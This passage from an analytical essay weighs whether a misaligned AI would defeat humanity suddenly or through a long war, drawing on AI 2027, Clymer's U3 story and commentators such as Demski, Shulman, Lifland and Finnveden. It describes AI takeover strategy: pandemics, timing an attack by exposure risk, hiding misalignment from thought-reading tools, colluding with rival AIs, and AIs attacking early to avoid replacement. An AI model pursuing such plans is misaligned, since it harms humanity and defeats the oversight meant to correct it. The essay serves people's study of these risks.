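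These replies answer the objection that a pandemic would leave survivors, provided that the AI is already secure. An AI with factories all over the planet would not need a disease that reached every island.

Waiting is too dangerous for the AI until its control is secure. The writer who proposed the three-step plan tells the reader that weakening people first is riskier, because they may have time to understand what is happening. The writer expects resistance to come from large nuclear-armed countries and to resemble the Allies' war against the Nazis more than a rebellion by individuals. The reader doubts this, arguing that such a country would have to do without AI to stay independent, and that countries using AI heavily would outmanoeuvre it.

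If the whole world surrendered at the same ratio of deaths to population as the Netherlands did after the bombing of Rotterdam, it would surrender after about a million deaths. But the Netherlands surrendered to an army that was already inside the country, its government carried on from London, and its allies drove the occupiers out within five years. Germany controlled the Netherlands but was still in danger from its other enemies. An AI would have to make every country able to hurt it surrender, or disable those that refused.

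The length of the exposed period matters, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose people have a 5% chance each month of finding and disabling the AI. Its chance of surviving would be 95% over one month, 74% over six months and 29% over two years. Now suppose the monthly risk starts at 5% but halves every month, because the AI is building new sites and its enemies are running out of weapons. Its chance of surviving would then be about 90%, however long the war lasted.

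The argument therefore depends partly on how quickly the AI's exposure would fall. In Clymer's scenario, it falls quickly because U3's factories grow while the old armies wear out. If the disease shut down the power stations and chip factories that the AI depended on, its exposure could rise instead. In *AI 2027*, the AI avoids this problem by waiting until it is nearly safe. None of this helps explain a sudden victory, because an AI that can take its time has already won, and before then it may need to hurry.

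### A better plan than any we can describe

Abram Demski objects to Buterin that a superintelligence would find a better plan than any we can describe, and this objection applies to the whole discussion. Another commenter on Kokotajlo's post says that *AI 2027* uses disease only because it is easy to imagine, and that naming the most likely method would require thinking like a superintelligence.

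If this objection is right, humanity could still lose, because the AI could use another method or prepare for longer if a plague would fail. Someone who already believes that a superintelligence would be far more capable than humanity should not become much more optimistic on learning that islands could keep a plague out by closing their ports.

The objection gives much less support to the claim that humanity would lose at once and without warning. The better plan is the one that best serves the AI's goals, which may be the safest plan rather than the fastest. The AI in *AI 2027* is already superhuman when it rejects an early coup in favour of years of patient politics. A very intelligent attacker might well prefer to go slowly unless delay is dangerous or a quick method is also reliable.

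Yudkowsky's lower-bound argument has the same limit. The nanotechnology example, if the machines would work, implies that a better mind could at least win within a second, while the disease example implies only that it could cause a catastrophe and then fight a war it might win. A better mind might still win suddenly, but the disease example gives no reason to think so.

Patel puts the chess version of Demski's point to Shulman, who replies that we can still describe the general course of a game against a much stronger player. Strong players build a better position and later convert it into captures. Shulman thinks that if an event is quite likely, it shouldn't be very difficult to outline roughly but coherently how it could happen.

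Outlines of an AI takeover are easy to find, but few describe a sudden one. Those few rely on nanotechnology or something equally speculative, or they place the sudden attack after the AI has gained control. This is some evidence that a sudden victory is less likely than a slow one, but it is not strong evidence, because people may be unable to outline a technology that later proves possible, as people in the thirteenth century could not have outlined an air conditioner.

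Clymer ran into the problem while writing his story. Once U3 had taken over a large share of the world's AI hardware, he considered the ending obvious and didn't much want to work out the details. But he disliked relying on a "superintelligence of the gaps", which he compares to the gods who resolve the plots of Greek plays, so he wrote out the steps. The result was months of open war, with treaties, decoys and human allies on both sides, though he warns that his guesses are probably wildly wrong.

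Some recent writing on catastrophic risk separates these questions. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (Chin, 2025) treats sudden and gradual loss of control as separate risks, each with its own chain of causes. Sienicki and Sienicki insist that every step from an AI's first harmful act to a permanent catastrophe requires its own argument. Demski's objection addresses who would win, but not how long the conflict would last or what people could do in the meantime.

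### What more time would change

The most obvious difference is that people would see warning signs, though they might explain them away, as they do in *AI 2027*. In that scenario, the tools for reading the AI's thoughts raise many alarms, but they are known to raise false ones, and the company persuades itself that these are false too. Eli Lifland, one of the scenario's authors, comments that the important question is whether people can learn to tell an aligned AI from a misaligned one in time. The AI would have to keep them from discovering a reliable test. Lifland thinks a superintelligence could probably do this, but that having to do so might seriously constrain an AI only somewhat more capable than people, especially over a long period.

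More time would also give rival AIs a chance to help or harm humanity. In Clymer's story, they warn people that U3 is dangerous, but officials dismiss the warnings because the companies behind those AIs are losing the race and would benefit from slowing the leader. In *AI 2027*, only the Chinese AI understands what its American rival is doing, because it would do the same, and the two make a deal against humanity. Lukas Finnveden, in the comments on Kokotajlo's post, thinks several misaligned AIs would probably cooperate in this way and divide the spoils. He imagines them arranging for each to keep some bargaining power after the takeover, so that none would have to rely on promises.

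Shulman expects AIs to disagree about timing, since those that face replacement have a reason to attack early. An early attack by an AI in a weak position would be more likely to fail, and its failure would warn people about the other AIs.

In a long conflict, people could bargain as well as fight. They could withhold their labour for as long as an AI needed human workers, or they could offer it resources. Tom Davidson argues that a small share might be enough, since an AI might value its first resources highly and each addition much less. He adds that only a few people, not all of humanity, would have to agree to provide them. Finnveden accepts this for an AI that is easily satisfied, but he thinks it would be difficult to give an AI lasting rights or power without a government's help. The AI could bargain too, and from a stronger position, as U3 does when it offers treatment in exchange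 for surrender.

A slower conflict might also give humanity a second try at building a dangerously capable AI, contrary to Yudkowsky's premise that it gets only one. If an AI attacked too early and people stopped it, even after millions of deaths, the survivors could study what had gone wrong and decide whether to build another.

People would get this second try only if they won, or at least kept enough power to prevent the AI from recovering. Losing a war over two years would be as final as losing it in a second. Even if people won, what they learned might not work against a more capable AI, which could avoid the mistakes that exposed the first one. The premise could therefore hold without a sudden AI victory, but it would then need a separate argument that people would lose the war or fail to learn enough from winning it.
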